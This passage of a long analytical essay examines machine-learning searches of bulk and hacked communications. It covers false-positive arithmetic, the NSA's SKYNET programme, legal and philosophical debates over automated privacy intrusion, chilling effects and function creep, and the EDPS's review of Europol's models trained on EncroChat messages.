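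The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, took a much less favourable view of the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Anderson quotes the board's 2014 finding that it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The programme mostly repeated what the FBI had already found out. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack.

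The same board was far more positive in 2014 about Section 702, which lets the NSA collect the communications of targeted foreigners abroad. More than a quarter of the agency's reports on international terrorism used material collected under the law, and that material had helped uncover previously unknown plots. This did not surprise the board, since the agency had a reason to target each person.

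Anderson warns against applying the verdict on phone records to Britain, where the services use such data for more purposes and much more often. In 2015 MI5, the domestic security service, applied 20,042 times for items from its bulk phone data. The warning is fair, although heavy use does not prove that the data was useful.

Like Section 702 surveillance, nearly all of the interception cases in his report began with a clue, such as a known plotter, a piece of malware or a list of leads. Analysts then worked outwards from it through the bulk data. Searching a whole population for strangers who look like terrorists is much harder.

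### How rare targets produce false alarms

William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, told the British parliament that bulk collection gives analysts so much data that they lose focus. Anderson found that GCHQ's filters handled the data better than this, but agreed that the risk of overload was undeniable. The problem is worst when a search has to find a few people among millions, because even a very accurate tool then flags mostly the wrong people.

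Three numbers decide how bad it gets. The *base rate* (b) is the share of people in the data who really are what the search looks for. The *false positive rate* (f) is the share of innocent people whom the tool wrongly flags. The third number is the tool's recall (r). Together they give its precision:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, 500 of them terrorists, a tool with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would find 450 of the terrorists. It would also flag about 50,000 people who are not terrorists, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be a terrorist.

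Now suppose police run the same tool on a hacked network of 10,000 accounts, half of which belong to offenders. It finds 4,500 offenders and flags only five innocent users. It flags so few because the network has far fewer innocent users to search, not because the tool has improved.

Police would need to show that half the users are offenders, and the available figures do not settle this. The EncroChat arrests up to June 2023 equal about a tenth of the network's users, but arrests do not establish guilt, some of the people arrested may never have had one of the phones, and police have not identified every user. Treating possession of the phone as evidence of crime does not help either, because almost every user would then count as an offender and almost nobody the tool flagged could count as a mistake.

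The guess about how many users are offenders matters less than it seems, as long as the false positive rate really is 0.1%. Even if only 100 of the 10,000 users were offenders, the tool would find 90 of them and flag about ten innocent people. The false positive rate is the more doubtful figure. A tool that rarely flags the general public could flag many innocent people on an encrypted phone network, such as a defence lawyer who often discusses cocaine shipments. The table, in which every number is invented, shows what happens if the rate is 5%. The last two rows cover a rarer target, people planning a murder.

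| Searched | Real targets | False positive rate | Found | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million people | 500 terrorists | 0.1% | 450 | about 50,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 accounts | 5,000 offenders | 0.1% | 4,500 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 accounts | 5,000 offenders | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10,000 accounts | 1,000 offenders | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 10,000 accounts | 100 offenders | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
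| 10,000 accounts | 20 planning a murder | 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 10,000 accounts | 20 planning a murder | 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

So one network can be a good place to search for drug dealers and a poor one to search for killers.

A defender of population-wide searches could point out that one person in 100,000 was a terrorist before the search, compared with about one in 112 among those flagged. Putting the flagged group through a second test with the same error rates would leave 405 terrorists and only 50 innocent people, provided the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same phone records, a taxi driver wrongly flagged by one will probably be flagged by the other.

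Repeated searches can also flag more innocent people. If analysts ran ten unrelated searches of a country of 50 million people, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, they would flag about 1% of innocent people, or 500,000, at least once. A service that keeps searching until it gets an answer should therefore record how many searches it ran.

### SKYNET

Leaked documents about SKYNET, an NSA programme, show what these rates looked like in an early system. The Intercept published the documents in 2015, and *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (McKendrick, 2019), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, summarises the figures. The NSA had metadata from 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan and knew of a small group of terrorist couriers. A machine-learning model looked for other phones with patterns of use similar to the couriers' phones. At a setting that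 found half of the known couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.008% of other users.

McKendrick calculates that this error rate would mean some 15,000 people wrongly identified, but that applies the rate to Pakistan's whole population of nearly 200 million. For the 55 million people in the data, the figure is about 4,400. If, hypothetically, 100 of those 55 million were couriers, the model would find 50, and about one in 90 people flagged would be a courier. A flagged person would still be about 6,000 times likelier to be a courier than someone picked at random. McKendrick reasonably concludes that the model was not effective by itself, but that metadata can hold useful clues.

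How the NSA used the results is disputed. Some press coverage suggested that the model had picked people for drone strikes. Martin Robbins discussed the claim in the Guardian in 2016 under the headline "Has a rampaging AI algorithm really killed thousands in Pakistan?" The error rates can't settle the dispute because they measure only which phones the model would flag, and the consequences depended on what analysts and commanders did next. If the output was one lead among many, 4,400 false alarms wasted analysts' time and exposed people to further surveillance, but if anyone chose targets directly from it, the result would have been catastrophic.

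### Why terrorists are hard to learn from

Software can learn from thousands of burglaries and car thefts, but terrorism cases are few and differ from one another. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) argue in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* that this makes machine learning unlikely to pick out future attackers from bulk data.

A tool with 99.9% accuracy would misjudge 10,000 people in a population of 10 million. Accuracy is a bad measure here because so few people are terrorists. If that population included 100 terrorists, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate.

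Because threats are rare, engineers often train a model on roughly equal numbers of threatening and non-threatening messages, but its scores then overstate the chance that a live message is a threat. The hypothetical murder message in Section 2 had a threat score of 0.94. If that score was right for training examples of which half were threats, and one message in 10,000 on the real network is a threat, then a live message with the same score has only about a one in 640 chance of being a real threat. Engineers can correct the score only if they know the true base rate.

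Models can also mistake coincidences for meaningful patterns. Attackers vary so much that a model needs many details about each person, and the more details it has, the more coincidences turn up. Verhelst and colleagues give the example of a link between terrorism and shoe size. If a model has 10,000 yes-or-no facts about each of ten known attackers, and each fact is true of half the population, any one fact has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being true of all ten. About ten facts will therefore fit every attacker by luck alone. A model that relies on those facts will do very well on the ten attackers but badly on the next one.

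Adding more names to the training data is not an easy fix. Governments keep long watch lists, but Verhelst and colleagues note that the American list contained many people who posed no threat. A model trained on it would repeat those mistakes.

People also change how they communicate. Newspaper coverage of EncroChat gave people a reason to change their phones and vocabulary. Anderson thought that encryption and anonymous devices were making bulk interception gradually less useful, except in defending against cyber-attacks.

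The argument is weaker when analysts already have a lead than when a model has to learn from old cases what a terrorist looks like. In 2009, after British police had broken up one cell, GCHQ searched the bulk data for signs of planning among the cell's possible overseas links. Analysts found an email address in contact with someone in Britain, which exposed a new plot and led to several arrests. The 2010 search for al-Qaida operatives, described in Section 1, also started from a lead.

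Verhelst and colleagues also wrote before today's large language models, which have learned from so much text that they can recognise a threat with few specially prepared examples. This ability helps more with messages than with phone records, and it does not change the base rate. Etaywe, a linguist who tested ChatGPT on texts by violent extremists, concluded that such models have "an investigative but not evidential value", according to Charles Darwin University's *Can ChatGPT flag potential terrorists?*.

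### Slang, jokes and Albanian

Search tools can also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. About a third of the Sky ECC messages were in Albanian, according to Belga, and models have far less Albanian text than English to learn from. Suppose a tool finds 90% of the threats in other languages but only 60% of those in Albanian. If a third of the threats are in Albanian, its overall recall is 80%, which seems respectable even though the tool misses four in ten threats in Albanian.

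Dialect can also affect who is wrongly flagged. If a tool wrongly flags messages in one dialect twice as often as those in the standard language, and 10% of innocent messages are in that dialect, its speakers will account for about 18% of the false alarms. A single overall error rate would also hide this difference, so police would need to test each language and dialect separately.

Slides from Europol (2024) give examples of messages for software to label. "Someone said they was gonna kill his kids" gets the label "threat to life". The label is right if the aim is to protect the children, but it would be unfair to the sender if police treated the labelled messages as a list of dangerous people, because the sender is only reporting what somebody said. Another message, "Sretan rodendan frende moj", is a birthday greeting to a friend in Croatian or a closely related language. The writer has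 left out an accent and used a slang word borrowed from English, as people do on phones, and software trained on newspapers might misread both.

Irony is harder because a joke can use exactly the same words as a threat. "I'll kill you if you're late again" is nearly always harmless between friends. The evidence that it is a joke is in the earlier messages or in how the two people normally talk, but a classifier that scores each message separately doesn't have that context. Code words cause the opposite error by making a real threat look like an ordinary message.

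Newer models probably do better. The Korean results on drug chats in Section 2 suggest this, and the Forensic Capability Network reports that its models could find abuse even in messages that used slang. But police seldom publish error rates for tools in daily use. The Algorithm Register entry for the Dutch threat model, for example, gives no rate for missed threats or false alarms.

### Does a human reader catch the mistakes?

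Police often reply that the software only decides what a person reads first. If so, a false alarm may mean only that an officer spends a minute on an innocent person, which is far less serious than an arrest. Ranking can even spare people unnecessary police attention. In a case from Anderson's review, someone phoned in a threat against an embassy in London. MI5 found in its bulk data that the caller was a known hoaxer, which saved the police an expensive response. McKendrick argues more broadly that accurate predictions could reduce the number of people under close surveillance.

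The argument is strong for a seized phone, where a detective would otherwise read everything, but weaker when a search flags 50,000 people. Checking each person for half an hour would take 25,000 hours, or about sixteen years' work for one reviewer. If reviewers cleared 95% of the innocent people, 2,500 would remain under suspicion, alongside at most 450 real targets.

Even when a tool is accurate, reviewers learn to stop checking its flags if almost all of them are right or almost all are wrong. On the invented network where half the users are offenders, an officer who approved every flag unread would be right 999 times out of 1,000, but would clear none of the five innocent people flagged. In the search of the whole country, an officer who dismissed every flag would be right more than 99% of the time, but would miss every terrorist.

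The experiment with eight forensic professionals in Section 2 gives a rough idea of whether people correct a machine or follow it. Their conclusions were right more often than the machine's answers they worked from, so they probably corrected some of its mistakes. But they did almost twice as well with the better system, so their results still depended heavily on the machine. The scores for people and machines measure slightly different things.

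Reviewers can also fail to prevent harm after a correct flag. McKendrick notes that an experimental algorithm had marked the Manchester suicide bomber as worth a closer look before his 2017 attack.

Human reviewers are unlikely to catch threats in the messages that the tool ranks lowest, because nobody reads those messages. Police could check a random sample, but this is a weak test when threats are rare. Suppose that officers read 2,000 randomly chosen messages from ten million that the tool did not flag, and find no threats. By a statistical rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by the sample size, or 0.15%. At that rate, the ten million messages could still include as many as 15,000 threats.

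## Does a search harm people whose messages no human ever reads?

Nobody reads most of the messages a search covers. In the invented network of Section 2, software scores ten million messages and a detective might open a few hundred. The people whose messages stay unopened will probably never hear about the search, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for twenty years about whether it harms them.

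### The argument that a machine cannot pry

In December 2005 President George W. Bush admitted that he had told the NSA to listen in on some communications without court orders. That year Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, defended large-scale data collection in a Washington Post article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He wrote that machine processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He argued that the first sift by computer even protects people, because it keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

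Litt (2016), in *The Fourth Amendment in the Information Age*, made a more careful version of the argument while he was the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies. He imagined a system that scans internet traffic for selectors, such as email addresses, and ignores everything else. He asked what actual harm is done if no one ever sees a message that doesn't match, or even knows that it exists. But he was willing to treat any government acquisition of digital information, including metadata, as covered by the Fourth Amendment, and to have courts weigh the real harms against the real benefits.

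Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, also makes human observation the test, but he includes what people can infer from the results. If police ask which of a ministry's 500 employees wrote to a certain reporter, and the software returns one name, the police also learn that the other 499 apparently did not, even though nobody has read those employees' messages.

In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, the philosopher Müller (2009) replied to Posner that any useful machine analysis of private data involves a breach of privacy, whether or not the machine understands the data. If it does, the analysis breaches privacy just as a person's reading would. If it does not, its output is only a probability, so a person has to look at the data before the result is any use, and that person breaches privacy. Müller adds that the result cannot justify the breach, because nearly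 everyone flagged by a search for terrorists is innocent, so a flag alone is not enough suspicion for a court order.

The second half of the dilemma proves less than Müller wants, because the person checking the results sees only the flagged messages. It shows that flagged people lose privacy, but not that the millions of others do. The first half matters more now that language models can summarise a conversation and answer questions about it. But Müller defines privacy as a matter of access by other *persons*, so he would still have to explain why a machine's understanding counts as a loss of privacy.

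The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, gives a better answer when it argues that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it determines the quality of the information the eavesdropper flags or keeps. On this view, nobody has to settle whether the software understands anything. The dilemma also leaves out software that understands nothing but still affects people, for example by producing a score that gets someone stopped at an airport without anyone opening a message.

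### A tool that forgets and a tool that remembers

A search tool might compare each message with a list of selectors and delete every non-match within a second. The English Court of Appeal considered a similar system in 2020, when Ed Bridges complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face in public. The system compared passers-by with a watchlist and deleted the data of people who didn't match. The court thought that the effect on Bridges was negligible, and that adding up the effects on everyone else was "not a question of simple multiplication". He won his appeal on other grounds, including that the rules left officers too much discretion.

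Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, report the main objection, that machine searching puts a whole population under surveillance even if each person barely notices. They also point out that British law gives special treatment to bulk personal datasets because most of the people in them are of no interest to the intelligence services. The law therefore already gives some weight to the number of people affected.

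American courts have sometimes treated an inspection as a search even when it showed officials almost nothing. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued the NSA, gives examples in *Protecting the Fourth Amendment in the Information Age* (2016), her reply to Litt. In one, a federal appeals court held it unconstitutional for a city to require all 15,000 people attending an annual protest to walk through metal detectors, although the machines detect only metal. Courts let police use sniffer dogs in some situations, partly because a dog reveals only contraband. But a message filter can look for lawful content. Cohn's example is an email that merely mentions a surveillance target.

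Even so, a tool that kept no record of the people whose messages it passed over would do little harm to them. But outsiders cannot see whether a tool keeps such records, and someone can change its selectors overnight. Mistakes can also return the wrong people. Cohn cites a coding error that made an NSA search for foreigners return people in the 202 area code, which covers Washington, D.C.

A tool that keeps its results is much harder to defend than one that discards them. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a student note in the Texas Law Review, infers how AI search tools at the CIA and NSA work from commercial search engines, because the official documents are heavily redacted. The software probably processes each message when it arrives and stores a vector representing its meaning, before anyone types a query. The note still argues that the law should focus on what a human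 can observe, since the software does nothing more until someone enters a query.

The state has already done the analysis before any human reads a message. Suppose police keep a score for debt, depression or political anger for each of 60,000 users. If no officer has looked at the scores, then in Litt's terms the government knows nothing new about anyone, but a later government could quickly sort the users by score. Misuse of a tool that keeps no scores does damage only from the day its selectors change, whereas stored scores expose years of past messages at once. Germany's Constitutional Court treats this kind of analysis as a separate interference with rights.

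Litt's best example was the NSA's bulk phone-records programme. He wrote that only a few trained analysts could search the data, and only for contacts of phone numbers reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. These rules for analysts did more to protect people than the fact that a computer held the records.

### What phone records give away

The scores can come from information other than the words of a message. Litt quotes Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote in 1979 that a list of dialled numbers could easily reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". Litt accepts this but argues that callers have already given the list to the phone company.

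Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested how much such records reveal in a study published in 2016. More than 800 volunteers installed an Android app that sent the researchers their call and text logs, without content, and information from their Facebook accounts. The logs covered about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts.

The researchers first tried to identify the owners of the phone numbers. Automated searches of Yelp, Google Places and Facebook identified 32% of a random sample of 30,000. With manual searches and a cheap commercial database, they identified 82% of a sample of 250. They then looked at patterns in the calls. One volunteer had received a long call from a hospital's cardiology group, spoken briefly to a medical laboratory, taken calls from a pharmacy, and phoned the reporting line for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The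 researchers inferred that the volunteer had a heart condition and confirmed it from public information.

The researchers chose not to ask other volunteers about some of the most sensitive inferences, including one about an abortion, so the study does not show how often such inferences are right. Someone who rings a cardiology clinic, for example, may be arranging a parent's appointment. But a wrong inference can do as much harm as a correct one if it ends up in a police file.

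Location data adds a good deal to what a search can reveal. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's location history from Google. At the time of the case, Google could place a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The police had about two hours of Okello Chatrie's data, or some 60 positions at that rate. The majority thought that even two hours could reveal deeply private activities. Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* gives as examples medical offices, houses of worship and the friends whose phones were moving alongside.

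### Do people change what they read and say?

Surveillance could also harm people by making them more careful, which researchers call a *chilling effect*. There is some evidence for this, though Litt dismissed much of the talk about it as speculation about what the government could do with its data.

In a study that Cohn cites, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. He compared the months before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the NSA's programmes. Views had been rising, but they dropped suddenly in June, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on which articles he included, and then trended downward. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same drop.

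The study's strength is that it records what people did without knowing they were being studied. The timing of the drop also fits an effect of the leaks. But page-view counts do not show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The study also cannot separate fear of machine searches from fear of human analysts, because the leaks revealed both kinds of surveillance at once.

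Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, tested the cause more directly with an experiment. She showed some of her 255 participants a reminder that the government monitors online activity, then asked all of them whether they would comment on or share an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. The reminder made people who believed that their opinion was unpopular less willing to speak. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, on one topic, minutes after the reminder, so it provides little evidence about how long the caution lasts.

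Cohn also cites Greenpeace, the National Lawyers Guild and gun-rights organisations, which sued the NSA and reported fewer help-line calls and other contacts after the phone-records programme became public. They gathered this evidence for the lawsuit, so I would give it less weight than Penney's counts.

A secret search discourages nobody from speaking freely until a journalist exposes it, but the state cannot rely on people not knowing, because European law requires clear public rules. Many people are also not worried. Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 British adults for *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* and found strong overall support for this kind of work. According to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, the survey also found that people know little about what the agencies do, which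 makes the support harder to interpret.

### Powers that outgrow their purpose

*Function creep* is the gradual use of a power or a dataset for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a well-documented case. It let investigators search a property in secret and tell the owner later, and the government defended it as a tool against terrorists. In the year to September 2013, the US courts counted 11,129 requests for such warrants and extensions. Only 51, about 0.5%, concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs.

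This could happen legally because Congress never limited the power to terrorism. Reusing stored messages is even easier, since investigators don't need to go anywhere. Cohn notes that the NSA's own rules allowed the reuse of intelligence data in domestic criminal investigations. There is a serious argument for such reuse, since few people would want analysts looking for a bomb plot to ignore evidence of a murder. The argument is weaker for lesser crimes, and it does not justify new searches for minor offences in data that the state could never have collected to investigate them.

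The threshold for suspicion can also gradually fall. Singelnstein and Dankenbring (2026), in *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie* ("Palantir as a door-opener to dystopia"), warn that risk forecasts and mass data analysis are moving German police control earlier and earlier, before any concrete danger exists.

### Lawyers, journalists and people already in the files

Some people, such as journalists' sources, have more to lose from a search than others. A source may lose a job or go to prison if the state learns that they spoke to a reporter, whatever they said. In 2014 London's Metropolitan Police disclosed that they had obtained the phone records of the Sun's political editor to find out who had leaked a story about a row between a minister and police officers. The police did not need to read any messages to do this. The British watchdog for communications data then found that 19 police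 forces had made more than 600 applications in three years to identify journalists' sources.

A classifier may flag defence lawyers' messages about their clients' crimes. Link analysis is worse for lawyers because it can make them look central to a network. If a lawyer has ten clients who don't know one another, all 45 pairs of clients connect only through the lawyer, who will have a higher betweenness (a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between other people) than any of them. American agencies have special rules for messages between lawyers and clients, but software has to recognise such a message before it can set it aside. A list of lawyers' numbers helps, but it misses clients who call from a new phone.

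Minorities whom police already watch closely face a similar distortion. Two districts might each have 20 offenders, but if police patrol one more heavily, they might know ten of its offenders and only five in the other. If software then examines 30 contacts of each known offender, it covers up to 300 people in the first district and 150 in the second, even though both have the same number of offenders. Police add any new offenders it finds to their files, which makes the next search more lopsided.

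Police files can greatly overrepresent some groups. In 2018 Amnesty International reported that 78% of the people on the Metropolitan Police's gang database were Black. Black people made up 13% of London's population and 27% of those police had identified as responsible for serious youth violence. Later that year, the UK's data protection regulator found that the force's use of the database had broken data protection law. The German government wants to give federal police automated data analysis. Rohrbach (2026) objects in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* ("Ducking the questions of the digital age") that the bills to do so leave protection against discrimination unresolved.

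### When automation spares people

Any harm from these searches has to be compared with the harm police do without them. Without such tools, police question neighbours, search homes, follow people and read whole phones, and many of the people affected are innocent. To find out who ordered a murder, detectives might read the messages of 50 people who knew the victim, whereas a good filter could show them one conversation.

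Bambauer makes the fullest case for this in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024). She defines "filtered dragnets" as searches, such as DNA matching, that start from a crime and look for a person, report someone only when the match gives at least probable cause, and withhold details unlikely to be relevant. She thinks they can increase both privacy and the number of crimes solved, because they can clear people who would otherwise have come under suspicion. She also argues that undetected crime is oppressive and unequal, and that banning these tools outright would be irresponsible. McKendrick suggests that better predictions in counterterrorism could confine coercive measures to violent people and direct milder ones to those at risk of radicalisation.

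This argument is strong for DNA and for known images of child abuse, where a match means something definite. Few messages are that clear. A filter's flag on "Uncle goes to sleep Friday" would seldom amount to probable cause, because so few messages are real threats.

The number of people searched also matters. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, checked all the letters arriving from the West but, Müller notes, could not fully check outgoing mail, because steaming open envelopes and reading the contents took so many people. Software removes that limit. If a tool cuts the number of messages officers read per person searched from 1,000 to 20, but police search 100 times as many people, officers read twice as many messages in total. Janjeva and colleagues recommend considering tools that intrude a little now to reduce intrusion later, but say this would first require developing a way to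 measure the reduction.

Bambauer's own worry is the power that filtered searches give officials. In 1984 Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could detect cocaine on anyone it was pointed at, and feared that police would cruise through neighbourhoods checking every home. Bambauer thinks filtered searches bring this close to reality. If nearly everyone has broken some law and the state can easily detect it, officials can choose whom to punish, even if their software never reveals an irrelevant detail. She therefore wants courts to accept such searches only when police run them evenhandedly, and to allow arrests only for conduct serious enough to deserve prison. She admits that this would take a "seismic shift" in American constitutional law.

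## What happened when Europol built models on hacked messages?

After the EncroChat hack, Europol began developing its own machine-learning models to search the messages. It never used the models in an investigation, because the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, intervened first. Part of the dispute that followed ended only in November 2026, at the EU's Court of Justice.

### Seven models for one dataset

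Europol had already faced criticism over the data it held. Its mandate, a 2016 regulation, allowed it to process data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. But national police were sending it whole datasets, such as copies of phones and servers, and an analyst often can't tell which category someone belongs to before studying the data. Europol stored the datasets without sorting the people in them into these categories. The EDPS admonished it for this in September 2020, and Europol responded with an action plan in November.

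Europol had kept a copy of the EncroChat messages, which were a dataset of this kind. According to an EDPS document quoted by Solomon, Europol aimed to "develop seven machine learning models" and run them once over the whole dataset, so that analysts would have fewer messages to check. Its plans included further training BERT, a general language model, on operational data and using a ready-made model to compare faces.

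On 21 October 2020, a month after the admonishment, Europol informally asked the EDPS which legal basis it could use and whether the project needed a *prior consultation*, a formal review of new kinds of processing that carry specific risks. The EDPS replied in November that a consultation was necessary and postponed the question of legal basis. Europol resisted, arguing that machine learning was not a new type of processing. Solomon reports that the EDPS then started the procedure unilaterally. According to the EDPS, Europol submitted its risk assessment on 22 January 2021, so it probably gave in under pressure.

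In late November 2020 Europol told the EDPS that it was writing a policy on using operational data for data science. In January 2021 it said it would not adopt one, because in its view training and testing a model was not a separate processing operation.

The EDPS had two months to respond. At Europol's request, it treated the case as urgent and did not pause the deadline while it waited for more information. It signed its opinion on 5 March 2021, six weeks after receiving the risk assessment. Four days later, police announced the Sky ECC operation, which involved roughly a billion more messages. EncroChat had closed the previous summer, so police could no longer use the models to detect a murder being planned on it, but they might still have used them to find evidence of past crimes.

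### The objections and the remedies

The EDPS's most basic objection was that Europol's notification did not describe the processing. Europol had supplied a general description separately, but the EDPS could not follow the project from the choice of models to their use on real data. It could not tell how Europol would reach a suitable level of accuracy, whether it would retrain the models, or what would happen if the training data contained mistakes. It asked for a diagram of the data flows for each purpose and an explanation of what would trigger the process and how it would interact with other processes, but only in future consultations. This was lenient, since the EDPS had to judge this project without that information.

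The legal basis for training was also unclear. Europol may carry out "operational analysis", which its mandate defines broadly as all methods of collecting, storing, processing and assessing information to support criminal investigations. The EDPS accepted that this covered technical preparation, such as decryption, and running a model over messages to rank them or pick out names. But it doubted that this covered using the messages to improve the model itself. Unlike off-the-shelf software, these models needed further training on the case data.

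The next pages of the opinion are blanked out in the public version, but Europol later cited page 12 for a requirement to document why it needed the personal data and why less invasive means would not be enough. On the legal basis, Europol answered that training is a preparatory task that ensures a tool suits the data it will analyse. This argument is reasonable for a model that Europol trains on one case, uses on that case and then deletes. It is less convincing if the training data is kept after the case ends, and Europol had told the EDPS that it wanted to keep the labelled messages because they were important for improving the algorithm.

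On bias, Europol pointed out that its pre-trained models had not learned only from police data. The EDPS agreed that this helped, but Europol had not explained how it would keep biases in its own data out of a model such as BERT during further training, or shown that the face model worked equally well for different ages and ethnic groups. Europol had cited an accuracy of 99.8% on Labelled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. Even if that figure held for everyone, large searches could produce many false matches. If the model wrongly matched 0.2% of pairs of different people, comparing one face with a million others would produce about 2,000 false matches.

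The EDPS asked Europol to adopt procedures for finding and removing bias, to replace training data that reflected discrimination, and to monitor the models regularly and retrain them if necessary.

Training data can also differ from the data that the model will search. The EDPS gave the example of an object detector trained only on pictures of guns, which cannot recognise a chair. BERT was originally trained on Wikipedia and books, which are very different from drug dealers' chats. Europol therefore had to check whether the data behind its pre-trained models reflected the operational data, make sure that its training and validation data were statistically sound, and describe how it chose its test data. The EDPS also wanted statistical checks on each model's inputs and outputs.

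The demands on Europol's training data are hard to reconcile. Training a model on public text avoids the biases of police files but does not teach it how criminals write. Training on the hacked messages could fix this, but the EDPS had questioned the legal basis for doing so. A representative sample also has to include ordinary conversations by people who may have done nothing wrong, while the EDPS reminded Europol to use as little personal data as possible. Europol could have reduced the conflict by training on a small labelled sample with the names removed, though the EDPS would still have had to accept the legal basis.

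The EDPS was also concerned that errors could spread. A few wrong labels among tens of thousands of training examples would do little damage, but a faulty batch could matter, and so could a model's own mistakes once they reached Europol's databases. For example, a model might wrongly label Rico, the mechanic in Section 2's invented network, as a money courier, and an analyst might copy the label into Rico's file. A year later, a police force in another country could find the entry and have no way of knowing that it came from a model. If Europol then used the entry as training data, the next model would learn the same mistake.

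To remedy this, Europol had to mark everything that a model produced or that staff inferred from its output. It also had to document how it would detect and correct errors, and adapt its central logging system to trace model output through its databases. This was probably the most useful request in the opinion, because it would help to undo mistakes that everyone had missed. But the logging system did not yet let auditors check who had looked at which data, and the EDPS urged Europol to add that function.

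The EDPS was more satisfied with Europol's plans for human review. Europol had promised that its experts would verify every result, so that the output would be "faultless". The EDPS thought this involvement appeared meaningful, and asked only at what stage it would happen and whether Europol would use the experts' corrections for retraining. It could have pressed harder, since reviewers who see thousands of mostly correct results tend to stop checking them. The EDPS also asked Europol to justify how long it kept training data and to define who was responsible for what.

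The EDPS concluded that it did not have enough information to judge whether the project was lawful, but it did not forbid it. It told Europol to confirm that the datasets met the rules on categories of people or, if it could not, to carry out the action plan that followed the admonishment.

### A policy after all

On 11 June 2021, three months after the opinion, Europol adopted the kind of policy it had said in January it did not need. It copied many of the EDPS's demands almost word for word, but softened some of them. The EDPS had wanted Europol to replace discriminatory training data with a "bias-free" set, but Europol promised to do so only "whenever possible". If Europol could not measure a bias or reduce it to an acceptable level, it would decide whether the model was still fit for use with a caveat.

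Other parts of the policy are stricter. Experts must validate a model's output before it goes into any report. Staff must log every access to personal data, as well as the auditors' actions. Within three years, Europol reviews whether it still needs the training data, then archives the data until prosecutions end, because a court may want to examine how Europol trained the model. That would help defendants, but it also means keeping the messages for longer.

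Europol argued that it should build such tools itself because some member states lack the staff and software to analyse large datasets, and because buying from vendors, often outside the EU, would carry much higher risks for privacy. The second argument is fair, since an outside supervisor can inspect a model built in The Hague more easily than a company's secret product, but it holds only if Europol keeps proper records.

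In September 2021, ten EDPS inspectors visited Europol's headquarters and, according to Solomon, found almost no documentation from the period when staff were developing the models. The documents that Europol sent the EDPS all dated from after development had stopped, and they only partly reflected what the developers had done. The inspectors also found that Europol had not considered the risks of bias or statistical inaccuracy, although it had told the EDPS in February that strict safeguards against bias applied. Europol's analysts thought that the models were very unlikely to implicate the wrong person, but nobody could check this without records from the training.

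The EDPS thus stopped a project without ever banning it. Europol paused development when the consultation began, and could not show afterwards that it had met the conditions. The EDPS could do this partly because Europol had told it about the plans when asking for advice in October 2020. A supervisor has much less power over a project it doesn't know about. According to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), former Europol officials told journalists in May 2026 that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" outside its main computer system, and that data protection requirements did not apply to them in practice. Front-LEX, a group that brings test cases, has filed a complaint to make the EDPS ban these systems.

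### The order to delete data, and the law that followed

On 3 January 2022 the EDPS, which had already admonished Europol, ordered it to sort new datasets within six months and delete data about people with no established link to crime. Europol had a year to comply for the datasets it already held.

Investigators raised the serious objection that a phone number that looks irrelevant in January may turn out in December to belong to a trafficker, and police who have deleted it cannot find this out. The EDPS answered that its job was to apply the categories in the mandate, and that without a time limit Europol could keep innocent people's data indefinitely while it looked for a link.

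The EU's legislators then changed Europol's mandate. The amended regulation took effect on 28 June 2022, less than six months after the order. It lets Europol hold unsorted data for up to 18 months, or three years in justified cases. It also gave Europol a mandate to develop AI for criminal investigations, which Solomon reports it had previously lacked. Two transitional articles, 74a and 74b, let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already shared with it, according to eucrim's *General Court*.

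Parliament and the member states' governments, not a supervisor, should decide how long police may keep data, so setting new time limits was not improper in itself. The retroactive part of the amendment is much harder to defend, because Europol had known since at least September 2020 that it was breaking the rule, and the amendment spared it the consequences. If Europol expects legislators to change the law for it again, it has less reason to obey the next order.

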